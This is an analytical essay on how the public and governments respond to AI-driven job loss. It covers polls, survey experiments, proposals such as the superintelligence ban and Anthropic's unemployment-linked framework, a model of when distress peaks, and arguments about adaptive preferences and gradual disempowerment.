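The public's demands on AI governance are not only about jobs. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. But "protecting workers" could mean a ban, cash payments or training, so people who agree on the goal may disagree about a specific bill.

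Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a poll of working-class voters in which 84 percent supported free retraining for displaced workers and 79 percent supported making companies share the gains from AI with their workers through better pay, better benefits or shorter hours. The least popular idea in the poll, with 69 percent support, was taxing large companies that replace workers and putting the money into an unemployment fund.

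Most people also want the work itself. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which machines did almost all paid work. The results appeared in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, published in Ramamurti's newsletter in December 2025. Chan and colleagues note that 67 percent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Young people and nonvoters were the most attracted to a life spent on their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30 percent thought it would be good. Respondents preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, though consistent Democratic voters leaned towards the income. When asked who should own the robots and AI systems, respondents most often chose equal shares for every citizen.

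This poll bears most directly on the hope that norms will change, because its question was about a future in which hardly anyone works. Two thirds of respondents judged that future by today's norm. They can't know how they would feel after twenty years in it, but people who think this way will be voting when the change begins.

The demands also predate the current technology. In May 2017, 85 percent of 4,135 Americans told Pew Research Center that they would support limiting automation to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. Six in ten favoured a guaranteed income if machines took over many jobs, and 58 percent favoured a federal programme that would pay people to work. Support was already high when almost nobody had lost a job to AI, and respondents gave up nothing by expressing it, so polls like these are a poor guide to how much harder people will push for action as jobs disappear.

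Many respondents also doubt that anyone will act. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, worries most about AI taking jobs, including his own. He told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

### What people want after reading about automation

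Researchers have tried to measure how the threat of automation affects public demands by giving some people information about it and comparing what they want with what others want. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments with American workers, published as *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022). The information convinced people that automation threatened American jobs. But it did not make them less opposed to globalisation or more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology, Zhang told the Berkman Klein Center (2019) when an earlier version of the paper came out.

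A larger experiment had a similar result. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States in March 2022. Some read a news story about a factory where new technology would put up to 150 people out of work. Others read that the technology would destroy some jobs, create others and perhaps lower prices, and a third group saw tables with figures for each of these effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the fairness of the company's decision at an average of 3.23 after the news story, 3.68 after the vague description and 3.37 after the tables. Prices mattered most, with ratings averaging 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same.

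The groups did not differ in their support for eight government policies, from a basic income to a tax on automation, and every group favoured retraining most. But everyone in the experiment read about automation, so the results can't show what people would have wanted if they hadn't.

Telling people that automation is close has not increased their support for government help either. In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon told 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace most kinds of worker by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it sounded more believable. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for retraining or a basic income.

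In the largest study, reading a politician's statement did change opinions, though briefly. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how far each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

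| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

The petitions were real petitions on Change.org. About 43 percent of the sample said they would sign one, and around 3 percent did. Battiston et al. conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation, but the pessimistic statement did not reduce it. Hearing that things might turn out well seems to have given people a reason not to sign.

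When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the differences in demand for intervention had disappeared. The American election had taken place in between and the sample was smaller, but a 6.7-point effect from reading three paragraphs would probably have faded anyway.

An average effect close to zero can also result from changes in opinion that offset each other. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation's likely effect on the labour market. The findings reduced their fears, but the effect on the policies they wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some groups' preferences shifted in opposite directions.

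Seeing AI at work may change people's policy views more than reading about it. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for restrictive policies, such as regulating AI or taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In a British experiment with 1,041 adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) had people use generative AI themselves. Those who used it felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet became more supportive of progressive social policy.

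These experiments show that warnings alone rarely change what people want from government, which matters to campaigners. They are much weaker evidence of what people will want after real layoffs, because none of them took away anyone's job. Imports and robots did change votes in the regions where people lost work to them.

Researchers also disagree on whether the parties will fight over AI. Battiston and colleagues found that political statements pulled people towards the balanced petition. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein, Magistro and others in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects were already divided along party lines. If that division deepens, it could block legislation even while most voters want some protection.

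### Proposals by December 2026

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw AI that surpasses humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its main target is superintelligence, but the pause would also delay some automation. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress.

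Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also announced an AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would slow AI by limiting the computing power it needs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, lists the act among its sources.

The most detailed plan for paying people comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarises its Economic Policy Framework, which ties policy to the unemployment rate:

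| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts holding shares in AI companies, wage insurance, tax incentives to keep staff, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer and automatic unemployment insurance, retraining, help for the worst-hit sectors |
| Above past peaks | Payments that move towards a basic income, taxes on consumption, capital gains and AI use, public money for jobs that involve caring for or dealing with people |

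If jobs are lost faster than the economy can adjust, Anthropic would also support slowing AI development, provided the rule applied to every company. Anthropic would owe some of the taxes it proposes, and its proposal puts those taxes last. Windfall Trust points out that Anthropic has not promised to give the public any of its own shares.

The unemployment rate is also a poor trigger. Windfall Trust warns that the rate would lag behind the damage and understate it, because many displaced people would leave the labour force or never enter it. People leaving the labour force had already lowered the American rate in November 2026.

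The norm effect suggests another problem with the order of these measures. Joblessness is most shameful where few people share it, and Chadi's German results suggest that people feel less shame about a payment when they don't have to prove they are poor to get it. But the most universal payments in Anthropic's framework would come only once joblessness had already lost some of its stigma. The capital accounts would help earlier, since children and young adults would have them too, but people living on savings still have to explain why they aren't working.

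Some people who reject a basic income support a related idea from Sanders, that the public should own a stake in AI companies. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic group, called it "part of a solution", according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026).

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want governments to keep work available by steering AI towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) recommends bringing taxes on hiring and training people closer to those on buying equipment and software, awarding grants and prizes for useful designs, and hiring AI experts into government. A reply, AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), objects that millions of business decisions determine what a technology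 does to jobs, and that officials can't predict the result. This objection applies least to the tax change, which reduces the tax incentive to replace people without requiring officials to choose the right machines.

Voters may be most receptive to ordinary retraining. In a Milken Institute–Harris poll reported by Fortune (2026) in May, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programmes to move workers into new jobs. But retraining requires jobs for workers to move into, so it suits a changing labour market better than a shrinking one.

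### When distress would be greatest

Under the norm effect, each jobless person suffers less as joblessness spreads, but there are also more jobless people. Howley and Knight's estimates for English neighbourhoods can show how these combine. Multiplying the size of their wellbeing gap by the share out of work gives the extra distress, in GHQ-12 points, averaged over all adults of working age:

extra distress per adult = share out of work × (1.96 − 2.52 × share out of work)

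| Share out of work | Gap for each jobless person | Extra distress per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.83 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| 39% | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 78% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The total loss peaks when 39 percent of people are jobless, which is half the break-even rate, as it would be whenever the loss per jobless person falls in a straight line. Between 5 and 20 percent, each jobless person's loss shrinks by a fifth while the total more than triples. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace roughly 9 percent of workers over a ten-year transition. Even with a norm effect this strong, that would be far below the peak, and further job losses would still increase the total.

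The location of the peak is little more than a guess. Given the margin of error in the English estimate, the peak could be at 22 percent, or there could be no peak. The formula also leaves out the fear of people who still have jobs. In the German estimates that included it, the average man's loss was greatest at about 58 percent unemployment. Finally, the formula assumes that attitudes change as quickly as joblessness does. If they lag by ten years, a fast wave of layoffs would hurt more than the table shows, because people would lose their jobs while the old norm still held.

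Demand for action might follow a similar path, rising while many people are losing jobs and many more fear losing theirs, then falling once joblessness is ordinary. If a government waited until then, fewer voters would see joblessness as an emergency, and people who had stopped looking for work might be slow to return to it, as in Clark's account of hysteresis. Businesses and hospitals would also have come to depend on the machines, which would make any restriction more expensive.

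There is little evidence that people come to see not working as normal, at least within a working life. Everyone offered a job under the Austrian job guarantee took it, most after years of unemployment. But public demands could also fade because people give up. The long-term unemployed in Poland blamed companies and governments, yet were less willing to protest. Governments would find it hard to tell resigned voters from contented ones.

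### Helping people adapt, or slowing the change

If machines can do most work more cheaply, keeping people in those jobs costs everyone else something. Survey respondents seem to accept this, since they considered automation much fairer when it lowered prices. Shame about not working, by contrast, has no use once there are too few jobs to push people into. The well-being of unemployed European men improved soon after they reached pension age, which suggests that governments can lift some of that shame fairly quickly.

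Chan and colleagues favour helping people adapt, but they think a basic income alone would fall well short, because it would not replace a job's other benefits or the social standing people lose, and because recipients would depend on whoever paid it. They recommend combining it with civic roles, volunteering and public jobs. They expect a basic income to come closer to being enough in countries where the work norm is weak.

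The case for slowing automation rests partly on how people leave their jobs. Magistro and colleagues describe research by Thomas Kurer and Aina Gallego on routine jobs that technology gradually eliminated. Many of the workers stayed until early retirement, and employment fell mainly because more people left and fewer joined, not through layoffs. A worker who stays until early retirement goes straight from a job to a pension instead of becoming unemployed at 50. A slower pace would also give governments time to set up payments and public jobs before most people needed them.

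However, gradual change shifts the harm instead of removing it. If firms shrink by not hiring, the harm falls on young people, as already seems to be happening in the occupations most exposed to AI. Slowing down also means spending longer at the levels of joblessness where distress is greatest. If society took twenty years instead of ten to go from 5 to 78 percent out of work, the total distress in the table would double. So slowing the change reduces distress only if it greatly reduces the number of people unemployed against their will at each stage, or if society uses the time to stop short of the level of joblessness where distress peaks.

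Slowing AI development for safety might not slow job losses much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario in which the United States and China limit computing power and verifiably hold back AI development. According to Windfall Trust, the scenario still projects economic growth of 50 percent in 2032. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought worries that holding back algorithms while computing power keeps growing would make progress far more explosive if the agreement collapsed. Workers would then be displaced suddenly despite the slowdown.

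A government could combine the two approaches by delaying automation where layoffs would be sudden and, in the meantime, making it more acceptable and more secure to be out of work. But it wouldn't be safe for the government to relax just because surveys showed less distress.

### Content, but with less power

The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that contentment is a poor measure of how well people are doing, because people in hopeless situations learn to want less. Philosophers call these reduced wants adaptive preferences. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen lists "the hardened unemployed" among those who may learn to take pleasure in small mercies. His best-known evidence is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen believed the widows had learned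 not to expect good health, or not to complain about lacking it, rather than that they were healthier.

Applied to automation, the objection is that people could adapt to joblessness and report little distress even though they have lost things they still need. A family might no longer mind that nobody works, yet depend on a payment that the next government could halve. The children of Marienthal had cut their Christmas wishes to a third of what other children asked for, but wanting less did not make them better off.

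Security can matter a good deal even when it doesn't affect how satisfied people say they are. Chan and colleagues cite a study of American marriages in which having their own income helped women leave unhappy marriages but did not make satisfied wives more likely to leave. A satisfied wife with no income and one with a salary could give the same answer in a survey, and the difference between them would appear only if the marriage went wrong. The same could be true of citizens who live on a government payment or a company's dividend.

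One reply to Sen is that adaptation is often sensible. A pensioner who no longer wants promotion is not deluded, and an official who is allowed to dismiss people's contentment as false can justify almost any policy. Jon Elster distinguishes people who deliberately change what they want from people whose wants shrink without their noticing. Researchers could investigate this difference by asking survey respondents whether they would take a suitable job if offered one, and how many months they could support themselves if their payments stopped.

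Another reply is that the unemployed in the European panels hardly adapted. The first people AI displaces will therefore probably complain, which makes the danger Sen describes less urgent for them than for their children, who may never have earned a wage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, extends the worry from individuals to whole societies, arguing that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Workers could strike, and rulers who ruined the population lost tax revenue. If AI can do the work and produce the revenue, those in charge have less reason to keep people well off, even if no AI seizes power or means any harm. The losses would also reinforce one another, since companies enriched by AI could use their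 money to weaken the laws meant to restrain them. The change could be slow enough that no single step provokes resistance, and a population that had adapted to each step would be even less likely to resist.

The Gulf monarchies, where governments rely on oil revenue and citizens depend on the state, give some support to the argument that people lose political power when they have no labour to withhold. But pensioners in rich democracies are a strong counterexample. They don't work, yet governments treat them generously because they vote. Norway has also stayed democratic while relying partly on oil revenue. And AI would still have owners, so some people would keep a great deal of power.

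These replies are only partly reassuring. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Pensioners can count on support from younger voters who expect to draw a pension themselves, and from relatives who would otherwise have to pay for them. A permanently jobless majority would have the votes, but it would lack the backing of workers whom the government needed, so it could lose power even if other people kept theirs.

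If Kulveit and his co-authors are even partly right, people have the best chance of securing a lasting claim on the proceeds of automation while employers still need workers. An equal share in the machines, the most popular answer in the Blue Rose poll, would be harder to take away than a benefit if the law treated it as property. Under Anthropic's framework, the largest payments would not begin until unemployment had passed every earlier peak, and by then the people who needed them would have little bargaining power beyond their votes.
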